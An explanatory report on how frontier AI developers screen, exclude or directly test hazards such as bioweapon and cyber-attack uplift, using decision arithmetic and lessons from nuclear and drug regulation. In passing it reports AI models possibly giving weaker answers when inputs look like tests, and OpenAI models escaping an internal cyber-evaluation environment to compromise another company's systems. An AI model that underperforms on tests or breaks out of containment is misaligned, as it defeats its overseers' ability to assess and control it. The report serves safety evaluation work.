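# Using modelling to decide which AI hazards need direct testing and which can be excluded

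## What it means to exclude a hazard without testing for it

Companies that build the most capable AI systems test them for dangerous abilities, usually before release. They check, for example, whether a system could help a person with no training in biology make a weapon or could break into a well-defended computer network. Many companies test under a written policy called a frontier AI safety framework, which states what they will measure and how they will respond to a bad result. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that drew on more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025.

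The most informative tests are slow and expensive, so developers do not run all of them on every AI model they train. Much of safety assessment therefore consists of deciding not to test. A developer may conclude that the full experiment is unnecessary based on the amount of computation used in training, the model's scores on an automated exam, or an argument about what an attacker would still lack even with the model's help. This conclusion may well be right, but it is an inference from cheaper evidence and can be wrong in ways that only the experiment would reveal.

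### Hazards, risks and two kinds of model

Safety engineers distinguish hazards from risks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that an AI system is safe, gives the usual definitions: a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Good locks and sprinklers at a chemical store next to a school lower the risk, but the store is still a hazard. A hazard category is a class of possible severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or large cyber-attacks. A developer who excludes a hazard is claiming that the risk from a particular AI model is too low to justify measuring it, not that the source of harm has gone away.

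The word "model" has two meanings in this subject. An AI model is a trained computer program that takes inputs and produces text, predictions or other outputs. A risk model describes, often with numbers, the steps by which an AI capability would lead to harm. It covers who attacks, what they need, where the AI helps and how likely each step is to succeed. (Developers usually call the version without numbers a threat model.) "The model indicates low risk" could refer to either, and the two readings carry very different weight, because an AI model's failure at a dangerous task in an experiment is evidence about that AI model, while a low estimate from a risk model follows from the assumptions someone put into it.

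A direct test is an experiment that measures the dangerous capability or its effect, such as a trial in which some people attempt a task with the AI model and others without it. A screen is an inexpensive procedure whose result decides whether anyone runs the direct test. Exclusion is the decision that a hazard needs no direct test because a screen or a risk model has ruled it out. The same exercise can be both a direct test and a screen, as when a quiz on laboratory troubleshooting measures troubleshooting knowledge directly but is only a screen for whether a novice could produce a pathogen.

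To exclude a hazard, a developer also needs some reason to think that the screen would have detected it if it were present. Bengio and colleagues note that when a red team, a group of experts who try to provoke dangerous behaviour, finds nothing, it has not shown that the risk is low, because flaws often escape notice, particularly when the team has little access or money.

### Thresholds, uplift and elicitation

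Test results are compared with a capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which a developer or regulator treats an AI model as dangerous in a category. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes an if-then arrangement in which reaching the threshold may lead to closer assessment and stronger safeguards.

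The wording of the thresholds needs interpretation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) includes Amazon's threshold for cyber-attacks in a table dated January 2026. An AI model meets this threshold if it gives a moderately skilled person "material uplift" in finding valuable software flaws and automating their exploitation. Other companies write "significant" or "meaningful" instead of "material". The Forum concedes that there is no agreed amount of uplift for any of these words, so a claim that an AI model falls short of the threshold is partly a judgement about what the threshold means.

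Uplift is how much an AI model raises a person's chance of completing a task. If 20 in 100 people succeed with a search engine alone and 30 in 100 succeed with the AI model as well, the uplift is 10 percentage points. The comparison includes the search engine because evaluations are usually meant to measure marginal risk, the risk that the AI model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Measured uplift can also be zero or negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

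Elicitation is the effort to bring out an AI model's full ability in a test. Testers refine their prompts, supply software tools, allow more computation per answer, and sometimes train a version that does not refuse harmful requests. They do this because a low score supports excluding a hazard only if the model lacks the skill. The model may instead have refused, been given a poor prompt, or produced weaker answers because the input looked like a test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) raises this last possibility about a dip in the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which may reflect poor elicitation rather than lower ability.

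How much effort testers should put into drawing out a model's abilities depends on the attacker they have in mind. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) advises matching what a realistic adversary could manage, plus a margin, because users keep finding better techniques after release and may, some months later, bring out an ability that nobody could at launch.

### Three decisions that look alike

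"Not testing for" a hazard can mean any of three decisions, which different people make at different times using different evidence.

A company's framework sets out which hazard categories it will examine at all, for all its AI models together. The Frontier Model Forum found growing agreement on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber-attacks, and dangerous autonomous behaviour, but the lists still vary. In the editions that Bengio and colleagues compared, NVIDIA's framework covers persuasion and large-scale unlawful discrimination but not AI self-improvement, and OpenAI's does the reverse. If a company leaves a category off its list, it runs no tests for that category, so no test result can correct the omission.

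Once a category is on the list, the developer must decide whether a particular AI model needs testing for it, often before training has finished or even begun. According to the Frontier Model Forum's report on capability assessments, some developers set a cut-off in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training. A model below the cut-off can skip assessment unless it has a special purpose that calls for a closer look, for example if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Models that the developer expects to score well below the most capable models on general benchmarks typically skip it too. The Forum treats this early screening as enough evidence of lower risk on its own, but gives no figure for how often it has let a dangerous model through.

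The escalation decision comes later, when a cheap test has produced a result and someone must decide whether to pay for an expensive one. At that point the developer at least has a measurement of the AI model, but it is difficult to determine what that measurement implies about the harm.

In biology, a cheap written test and a costly laboratory trial gave different results. Carter Musheno describes both in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the written test, non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (If 10 in 100 people succeeded without the model, about 34 in 100 would succeed with it.) In the laboratory trial, 153 participants had to do the physical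 work, and access to AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed its several stages. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds the same pattern across the evidence on biological risk, with large uplift in information, substantial uplift in design, and low, uncertain uplift over the full chain of practical steps.

A developer who relied only on the written task would have overestimated the danger, an error that costs money and may delay a release. Excluding a hazard risks the opposite error, in which a model scores poorly on the written task but gives real help in the laboratory. These two studies provide no evidence on how common that is. The laboratory result also doesn't prove that the effect was zero, because a trial of 153 people can miss a moderate effect. Developers have since released stronger AI models than the ones it tested.

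### The usual order of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum's April 2025 report orders the tests from least to most resource-intensive. The Forum's *Publications* page lists no later edition. Members wrote the report about their own practice, so it is good evidence of what they aim to do but weaker evidence of how well their practice works.

Assessment starts by comparing the new AI model with a reference model, which is one the developer has already assessed. Testers mostly run automated benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with fixed scoring, and can finish within days. The comparison is reassuring if the new model is weaker in every area than a model the developer judged safe without any safeguards, or if it is about as capable as a model that particular safeguards made safe and will have the same safeguards. Either way, the comparison only shows safety relative to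 the reference model, so if the earlier assessment was wrong, the new one is wrong too.

If the developer cannot clear an AI model through the comparison, it next tests specific bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a step that experts believe stops most would-be attackers, such as laboratory work that requires hands-on skill. For AI models approaching a threshold, these tests take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if early findings need deeper investigation. If the AI model cannot get a novice past the bottleneck, the developer infers that the attack remains out of reach, however much the AI model helps with other steps. This inference holds only if the experts chose a real bottleneck and the attacker has no way around it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an attacker could get around a bottleneck by using a second AI model that is strong where the first is weak.

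Where no bottleneck remains, the developer can simulate the whole threat, or a long stretch of it. Novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the attack, some with the AI model and some without, or the AI model works alone against software in an isolated test environment. Such a simulation can measure uplift, and it does not depend on guessing which step is hardest. However, it may overstate the danger, because the organisers give participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find. It may also miss the danger if the sample is small or the stand-in is unrepresentative.

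Simulations are also so demanding that the Forum doubts developers can run them for every AI model. It suggests running them periodically and applying the results to representative AI models. Developers would then assess most AI models by inference, even at the most direct stage of the process.

In practice, developers do not always follow this order. The Forum calls the sequence a "conceptual framework" and notes that developers often run different kinds of test in parallel, or hold an early uplift trial to check whether a supposed bottleneck is real. In a later report on cyber risk, the Forum adds that a single evaluation is unlikely to establish whether an AI model has crossed a threshold, so developers should weigh several together.

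### One AI model through the three decisions

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose AI model named Alder. The company, the model and all figures here are invented. The company's framework lists two hazard categories, biological weapons and cyber-attacks.

Staff left political manipulation off the framework's list of hazards two years earlier because they saw no credible path from persuasive text to sudden, irreversible harm. As a result, Alder is not tested for manipulation, and its successors won't be either, however persuasive they become, until someone rewrites the framework.

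Alder's training compute is above the company's cut-off, so the company cannot skip assessment on that ground. On cyber benchmarks, Alder scores consistently below Birch, last year's AI model, which the company released without special safeguards after a full assessment. The company therefore excludes the cyber hazard without trying Alder against a test network. Alder scores above Birch in biology, so the company cannot use the comparison to exclude the biological hazard.

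The testers therefore turn to a bottleneck, troubleshooting. They prepare a version of Alder that does not refuse, give it search tools, and ask novices to use it to work out why laboratory procedures have failed. The novices solve 30% of the problems, while virologists working without Alder solve 65%. The company decided beforehand that it could exclude the hazard if novices scored below two-thirds of the expert score, which here is about 43%, so it excludes the hazard and cancels the laboratory trial. The exclusion is now justified only if troubleshooting is what stops novices and the testers got as much out of Alder as an attacker would. It also requires that people well short of expert skill cannot do severe damage, which the Frontier Model Forum labels an assumption of this method.

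Alder's release report includes no full experiment on manipulation, cyber-attacks or biological weapons. These gaps look the same in the report, but the company knows more about some of the hazards than others. It knows nothing about Alder's ability to manipulate people. On cyber-attacks, it has benchmark scores and an old assessment of a different AI model. On biological weapons, it has measured Alder itself, but only at one step.

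If the novices had solved 60% of the problems, the company could not have excluded the biological hazard. It could then have either paid for the laboratory trial or skipped it and applied its safeguards as though Alder had crossed the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers applied heightened safeguards as a precaution in 2025, some because they could not rule out that further evaluation would show their models had crossed a threshold.

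## Test, exclude or assume the worst: the decision in numbers

After screening for a hazard, a developer like Alder's can exclude it, test for it directly or assume the worst. Assuming the worst means skipping the test and applying the safeguards that a dangerous result would have required. Simple arithmetic shows when each option makes sense and which missing figure makes the choice hard.

### When a direct test is worth its cost

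Take testing and exclusion first. After a screen has cleared an AI model, a direct test is still worth running if

chance of danger × loss × share of the loss the test would avert > cost of the test.

The chance of danger is the probability that the AI model is above the capability threshold even though the screen cleared it. The loss is the average harm if the developer releases such a model without safeguards. That average includes the many cases in which nobody misuses the model, so it is much smaller than the damage from the worst possible attack. The share averted is below 100% because the test may miss the danger, the safeguards that follow a bad result may fail, and attackers may switch to another model.

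As an invented example, suppose 2% of the AI models reaching a screen are dangerous, the loss is $10 billion, and a direct test costs $2 million and would avert half the loss. The screen has a specificity of 80%, meaning that it clears 80% of the harmless AI models. The calculation also needs the screen's sensitivity, which is the share of dangerous AI models that it flags.

Out of 10,000 AI models, 200 are dangerous and 9,800 are harmless, and the screen clears 7,840 of the harmless ones. If its sensitivity is 90%, it also clears 20 of the dangerous ones. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous is therefore 20 in 7,860, or about 0.25%. Multiplying that chance by $10 billion and then by a half gives about $13 million, more than six times the cost of the test.

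| Sensitivity of the screen | Dangerous AI models cleared, out of 200 | Chance of danger after a clear screen (about) | Value of the direct test (about) | Decision if the test costs $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 1.3% | $63 million | Test |
| 90% | 20 | 0.25% | $13 million | Test |
| 99% | 2 | 0.025% | $1.3 million | Exclude |

The decision changes when the screen's sensitivity is about 98.4%. A developer who believes the screen misses 1 in 100 dangerous AI models should exclude the hazard, but one who believes it misses 2 in 100 should test for it. Few people could justify choosing one of these estimates over the other.

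Specificity matters much less here. Raising it from 80% to 95% in the bottom row only lowers the value of the test from $1.3 million to $1.1 million. It mainly affects the cost of testing, because at 80% the screen sends 1,960 harmless AI models in every 10,000 on to the expensive stage.

The loss and the initial 2% matter as much as the sensitivity, and nobody knows them well either. If the loss is $1 billion instead of $10 billion, the test is worth only $1.3 million at 90% sensitivity, and exclusion is the better choice. Sensitivity, unlike the other two, is a property of the screen itself, so a developer could in principle measure it by experiment. Developers need this figure for every screen, including a cut-off in training compute, which costs almost nothing to apply.

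### Why nobody knows the sensitivity

To measure the screen's sensitivity, a developer would collect AI models already known from better evidence to be dangerous, run the screen on each, and count how many it misses. This is difficult because of the number of models required.

Suppose the screen flags all of them. If its true miss rate is m, the chance that it flags all n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3, the bound is m ≈ 3/n when m is small, which statisticians call the rule of three. A developer who wants to show that a screen misses no more than 1% of dangerous AI models therefore needs to test it on about 300 of them with no misses. In the example above, where exclusion needs a miss rate below 1.6%, about 190 would be enough. A single miss among 300 would raise the bound to roughly 1.6%, leaving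 no margin below that threshold.

Developers have far fewer cases than that. OpenAI grades its AI models under a safety framework called the Preparedness Framework, in which the Critical level sits above High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cyber-attacks. GPT-6 Cyber followed, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, and thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's determination that two more models meet the threshold. If a screen had flagged all four, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 53%. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/n is too crude for so few cases.) A screen that misses half of all dangerous models would still flag four out of four about one time in sixteen. The four models are also hardly independent cases, since they came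 from one company in one autumn.

A developer could enlarge the sample by deliberately training AI models to be dangerous, or by checking whether the screen detects a harmless skill of similar difficulty. Either method would measure the screen's sensitivity on artificial cases, and the developer would still have to argue that the screen works equally well on real ones. The estimate would also be based on past AI models, which is one reason an exclusion is valid only for a limited time.

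Developers can raise a test's sensitivity without knowing how high it is. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that AI model, reports that an earlier AI model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, refused or deflected 30% of the questions on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, which lowered its score. When OpenAI decides whether an AI model has crossed a threshold, it counts such refusals as correct answers. This makes the test more likely to flag a dangerous AI model, but it also flags more harmless ones, which seems a sensible tradeoff.

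### When assuming the worst is cheaper than testing

If the screen flags an AI model, the developer usually can't exclude the hazard and has to choose between running the direct test and assuming the worst. In the example, at 90% sensitivity, 180 of the 2,140 flagged models (about 8%) are dangerous, and the direct test is worth about $420 million.

If it assumes the worst, it pays for the safeguards with certainty. If it tests, it pays for the test, and it pays for the safeguards only if the result is bad. Assuming the worst is therefore cheaper when

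cost of the safeguards × chance that the AI model is harmless < cost of the test.

This assumes that the test is accurate and that the safeguards work equally well either way. If the test costs $2 million and the AI model is almost certainly harmless, testing is the better choice when the safeguards cost more than about $2 million. If the chance of danger is 50%, that figure doubles to $4 million, because half the time the developer would pay for the test and still need the safeguards. Applying safeguards without testing therefore becomes more attractive as AI models approach a threshold. Testing also tends to cost more near the threshold, since borderline cases take more work to settle.

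Anthropic's decision to activate AI Safety Level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 fits this pattern. The threshold covered AI models that could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had judged an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, far enough below the threshold to release with ordinary protections. Opus 4 did clearly better on proxy tasks, and some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, and it noted that determining a model's status takes longer near a threshold. It also wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them and to start improving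 them through use. Claude Sonnet 4 had improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold.

Anthropic described its policy at the time as requiring the stronger protections both for an AI model that had reached a threshold and for one that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. Under such a policy an unfinished assessment leads to safeguards, whereas it would lead to an unprotected release if safeguards were required only once a model was found to have reached the threshold. Anthropic kept the right to remove the protections if further evaluation showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

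OpenAI had a different reason when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs software for its user, in July 2025. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating severe biological harm. OpenAI concedes in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence of this ability. But its previous models were already close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several minor improvements could together push a model over it.

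The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models for developers, gave the system ten very difficult biology questions that required literature searches. It answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3. On 15 hard virology questions it did no better than o3. Experts who tried it thought that inexperienced users would still need practical laboratory skills, and that its mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back by months. A developer could have read these results as grounds for exclusion. However, an OpenAI employee quoted in Fortune (2025) thought that releasing the system without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", although he could not be sure it was dangerous.

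### A screen that three AI models failed to settle

OpenAI explained its screen in more detail for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming system released in February 2026. The High threshold here covers models that remove the bottlenecks to large-scale cyber-attacks. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced vulnerabilities, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It chose a benchmark for each skill and set a pass mark, which it calls a canary threshold. Passing all three is necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. Earlier models had failed at least one, and OpenAI's leadership and safety advisers had judged them below High after also considering other evidence. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could not rule out a High rating and applied the safeguards.

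Requiring a model to pass all three benchmarks before the alarm is triggered lowers the screen's sensitivity. Suppose that each benchmark catches 95% of dangerous AI models and that their misses are independent. The screen then catches 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, of them. To reach the 98.4% in the earlier example, each benchmark would have to catch about 99.5%.

OpenAI is open about the benchmarks' limitations, some of which lead to false alarms while others could cause it to miss a dangerous model. Its simulated networks are too easy because they lack the active defenders and clutter of real networks, so they produce false alarms. CVE-Bench, the benchmark for consistency, covers only web applications, so an AI model that was weak there but strong against operating systems could fail it and still be dangerous. The list of necessary skills also comes from past attacks, and an attacker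 with cheap AI labour might be able to replace consistency with a very large number of attempts. OpenAI would presumably reply that so many attempts are easier to detect.

The pass marks can also separate AI models that are nearly the same. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as dangerous but excluded its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, which it had judged not consistent enough for a High rating. On CVE-Bench, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so the difference is about three attempts in 102. If that benchmark decided the matter, OpenAI had very little evidence for treating the two models differently.

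Precautionary ratings also make it harder to measure how well a screen works. Fortune (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing GPT-5.3-Codex as the company's first AI model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, but in the system card OpenAI says only that it could not rule this out. An AI model with a precautionary rating cannot count as a dangerous case in an estimate of sensitivity, because nobody has established that it is dangerous. A developer who skips the direct test saves its cost but loses one of the few cases it could have used to evaluate the screen.

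OpenAI restricted work on Astra as a precaution during testing, not as a substitute for it, and it did get an answer. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. An AI model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets when given only a general goal. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it continued testing. Astra then scored perfectly on a public benchmark. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new set of 20 more recent vulnerabilities and also commissioned expert assessments against a hardened browser and operating system. Twenty-five days after the first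 announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

### What the safeguards cost

The calculation also needs a figure for the burden of assuming the worst, but developers describe this burden mostly in words. For Opus 4, Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous content. Anthropic expected them to need moderate extra computation and to block some legitimate requests. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's parameters from theft. For Astra, OpenAI delayed parts of development and release by several weeks. It warned users that the safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems and some long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

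Much of this expense falls on the first AI model in a category. Once the safeguards exist, extending them to the next release is cheaper, and there is less reason to run a new direct test. In biology, for example, weeks after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning version as High "similarly to ChatGPT agent", and it treated GPT-5.3-Codex and the rest of its family the same way. In cybersecurity, before it had an AI model to apply the assumption to, OpenAI announced that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the High level.

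Assuming the worst protects people only if the safeguards work. One criticism of OpenAI's system card, *ChatGPT Agent*, is that the company did not say whether it had put its High-level security controls in place, and that outsiders could hardly check such a claim because the standard is so vague. If the safeguards are weak, a developer that assumes the worst in effect treats the hazard as if it had been excluded.

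Skipping the capability test therefore does not remove the need to test the safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing an early version of the model with its outer layer of biological classifiers switched off. This version refused about 2% of one set of hazardous biology requests, whereas earlier pre-release versions, also without the classifiers, had refused them all. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had blocked these requests throughout, so ordinary users would have been protected. But attackers sometimes get past classifiers, and some trusted customers have them switched off. OpenAI already had safeguards for biology, but without the outside test it might not have noticed that one of them, the model's own refusals, had almost disappeared.

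### What direct tests cost, and the harm they can do

SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later, and delivered its final report on 13 November. The assessment took 18 days, including a second round on updated versions. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, so it had four days to act on the final report. The assessment consisted of benchmarks and manual probing by virologists. A trial in which people carry out laboratory work would take much longer.

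Specialist labour is the other main expense. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had seven biosecurity experts spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse. Eight people from SecureBio also tested the system, and two virologists spent about ten hours trying to obtain dangerous help from it. OpenAI recruited another 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience to set a human baseline on one set of questions. Developers can reuse a human baseline, but they have to repeat the expert sessions for each new AI model. Some of the effort is wasted. During SecureBio's testing, the system apparently began to answer after a few seconds of reasoning instead of carrying out long searches. It scored below o3 on the affected questions, so a developer who took those scores at face value would have underestimated it.

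Since July 2026, the rule has had to count the harm that tests themselves cause against testing. That month, according to CSIS, OpenAI's models left the isolated environment of an internal cyber evaluation and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident as evidence of the growing risk in AI development. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Anthropic has also temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

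Containment makes testing safer but less informative. CSIS points out that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real networks, laboratories or crises, and argues that after these failures testers should not try to make them do so. Under the rule, a less realistic test averts a smaller share of the loss because it is more likely to miss what the AI model could do outside containment.

The danger of a cyber test also depends on the AI model, since a weak one is unlikely to break out. Suppose that testing a dangerous AI model causes $1 billion of harm on average, another invented figure. If an AI model has a 0.25% chance of being dangerous, this adds about $2.5 million to the expected cost of the test, and at 90% sensitivity the $13 million test is still worth running. If the chance is 50%, it adds $500 million, and assuming the worst is then cheaper than testing unless the safeguards cost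 more than about $1 billion. Better containment lowers that figure. While Astra's status was still in doubt, OpenAI tightened the controls on its test environments, and it ran further evaluations before settling on the Critical rating.

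## How nuclear safety and drug regulation exclude hazards by calculation

Nuclear engineers and drug makers also have to choose between testing for a hazard, excluding it and assuming the worst. Their regulators specify when a calculation is enough to exclude a hazard. These rules give exact figures, which AI developers' frameworks mostly lack, and have been in use long enough for some exclusions to prove wrong.

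### Screening the hazards around a nuclear plant

Earthquakes, floods, aircraft crashes and solar storms can all damage a nuclear plant from outside. Engineers estimate how much each adds to the risk through probabilistic risk assessment, which traces chains of failures from an initial event to damage and estimates how often each would occur. The usual measure is the core-damage frequency, the expected number of times a year that a reactor's core suffers serious damage. Engineers screen hazards because nobody can model every conceivable event this way, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), a survey of practice in six countries and several international bodies. In a three-stage procedure published by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, analysts list and screen the events, run a bounding analysis on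 those that remain, and study in detail any still left.

The first criteria, which the survey summarises from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), need few numbers. Analysts can exclude a hazard that cannot reach the plant, such as a tsunami at a site far inland, or one that develops slowly enough for staff to deal with it. They can also exclude a hazard that the definition of another already covers. Two other criteria compare the hazard with an event the plant's designers already planned for. Analysts can exclude the hazard if its worst case is milder and affects the same equipment in the same way, or if it is much rarer and its consequences are no worse.

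For the hazards that remain, American analysts turn to Part 6 of a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society. It allows them to exclude a hazard on any one of these grounds:

- The hazard meets the criteria in the Standard Review Plan, the NRC's manual for reviewing plants.
- A demonstrably conservative analysis shows that the design-basis event, the severity the designers planned for, happens less than once in 100,000 years on average, and that the chance of core damage if it happens is below 1 in 10.
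- A demonstrably conservative analysis puts the core-damage frequency from the hazard below one in a million a year.

The two numerical grounds amount to the same limit, since 1/100,000 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000. A "demonstrably conservative" calculation, elsewhere called a bounding estimate, sets its uncertain inputs so that the result overstates the risk. These criteria come from the 2013 edition, which the NRC endorses, according to EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute. There are newer editions, most recently ASME's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024).

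In addition to the calculation, the standard requires analysts to first identify every hazard that could affect the site and to define their criteria before applying them. They must then confirm each exclusion through a walkdown, an inspection of the plant and its surroundings on foot, because a calculation may rely on outdated drawings. They must also document their reasoning, and peer reviewers check that the analysis is conservative.

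The limit of one in a million a year makes sense only in relation to the plant's total risk. US guidance sets a ceiling of one in 10,000 a year on total core-damage frequency for plants that choose to use risk assessment in certain ways. An excluded hazard therefore adds less than 1% of that ceiling. *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV* (Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues, 2026) explains that the NRC expects a stricter limit at newer, safer reactors, in proportion to their lower risk. For a reactor whose internal faults cause core damage about once in a million years, the limit becomes one in 100 million a year.

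The engineers work through solar flares as an example. A flare stronger than the one of March 1989 occurs about 0.0196 times a year, or once in 51 years, and could cut the plant off from the electricity grid. If the chance of core damage without the grid is one in a million, these flares add about 2 in 100 million to the yearly chance of core damage. Astronomers have seen no sign of a still larger flare in four centuries, so the engineers use a statistical convention that counts zero events as half an event. This gives a rate of 0.5/400, or 0.00125 a year, which adds about 1 in a billion. The total is almost 50 times below the old limit but about twice the new one. The same reactor also fails the new limit for meteorites, at a little over 6 in 100 million a year.

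Fiely and colleagues work for Westinghouse, which sells such reactors, and they consider this extra analysis wasted effort. Among other changes, they suggest measuring each hazard against the plant's risk from all causes, or leaving out catastrophes so destructive that reactor damage would add little to the harm. However, there is good reason for the stricter limit. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor has a core-damage frequency from internal faults of about 4 in 10 million a year. Under the old limit, analysts could exclude a flood hazard of 9 in 10 million, more than twice the frequency they had calculated for internal faults. Excluded hazards also add up to a larger risk, since twenty of them just below one in a million a year total about 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the ceiling.

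The survey also found that few of the documents it covered dealt with uncertainty in screening, even though the average estimate and the upper bound can be far apart for rare hazards. Many gave a numerical threshold without explaining where it came from.

### Why Fukushima was unprepared for the tsunami

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the east coast of Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The tsunami was about 14 metres high, according to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima faced 14-metre tsunami*, published soon afterwards. The plant had been licensed on the assumption that a tsunami would reach 3.122 metres.

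That figure was the water level at a port 50 kilometres to the south after the Chilean earthquake of 1960, according to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*. The designers relied on records covering a few hundred years, but the extreme events that matter for a reactor may occur only once in 10,000 years. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, cut the ground for the first four reactors from its natural height of 30 to 35 metres above the sea down to 10 metres, mainly because pumping cooling water uphill is expensive.

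In 2002 TEPCO recalculated the tsunami height with a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. It ran 145 simulations, varying features of the earthquake such as the position and angle of the fault, and took the highest result, 5.7 metres. In 2009 it raised this to 6.1 metres using better data on the seabed and tides. TEPCO raised the seawater pumps, among other countermeasures, but the height in the licence remained 3.122 metres.

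These simulations were set up as a bounding estimate, but they bounded only the earthquakes on a fixed list, which the society's method drew from historical records. The list left out the deep trench directly off Fukushima because nobody had a record of a large earthquake there. In the same year, by TEPCO's own account, a government research body warned that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the trench.

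TEPCO tested this possibility in 2008 by taking the wave model of an 1896 earthquake further north and placing it off Fukushima. The calculated tsunami height was 9.3 metres at the pumps of the first four reactors and up to 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, where the ground was at 10 metres. The assumed earthquake was only slightly stronger than the magnitude 8 earthquake in the 2002 simulations, and most of the difference in the results came from its location. TEPCO took no interim measures while it waited for the result to be confirmed.

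It had some official support for waiting. In 2007 a disaster council in the Cabinet Office had decided to leave such an earthquake out, because it was unclear whether to assume a source where no earthquake had occurred before. But the record was too short to justify leaving it out. By the rule of three, 400 years without an event rule out only rates above about one in 130 years, at 95% confidence, and a nuclear plant's safety analysis needs to cover events a hundred times rarer.

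In a 2006 trial, TEPCO, the plant's owner, also estimated that a tsunami higher than 10 metres would come between once in 100,000 years and once in a million years, but it did not treat the result as a real frequency. If such a wave would almost certainly damage the core, even this estimate is at or above the American limit for exclusion. The American standard did not apply in Japan, but under a published rule like it, TEPCO could not have used this estimate to exclude the hazard.

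Japanese regulations also did not require operators to reassess a site's hazards periodically or when new evidence appeared. The owner of another plant, Tokai Daini, nevertheless acted on revised tsunami estimates in 2007 and decided to build a 7-metre wall to protect its emergency pumps.

### Predicting which drug impurities damage DNA

Drug regulators allow a computer prediction to replace a laboratory test. Every medicine contains traces of other chemicals left over from manufacture or formed as it ages, and some of these can damage DNA and cause cancer. Regulators and drug companies agree on common rules for these impurities through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The current text is the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Guideline on assessment and control of DNA reactive (mutagenic) impurities* (2023).

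The maker first lists the impurities it has found in the drug and those it expects, such as leftover reagents and by-products. It then searches the literature for evidence on each. The standard laboratory test exposes bacteria to the chemical and counts mutations. If nobody has run that test, the maker predicts its result from the chemical's structure using two kinds of software. One applies rules written by experts, such as a list of molecular fragments known to react with DNA. The other finds statistical patterns in the results for chemicals already tested. If neither raises an alert, the maker can treat the impurity as harmless to DNA without testing it.

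| Evidence about the impurity | What the maker does |
|---|---|
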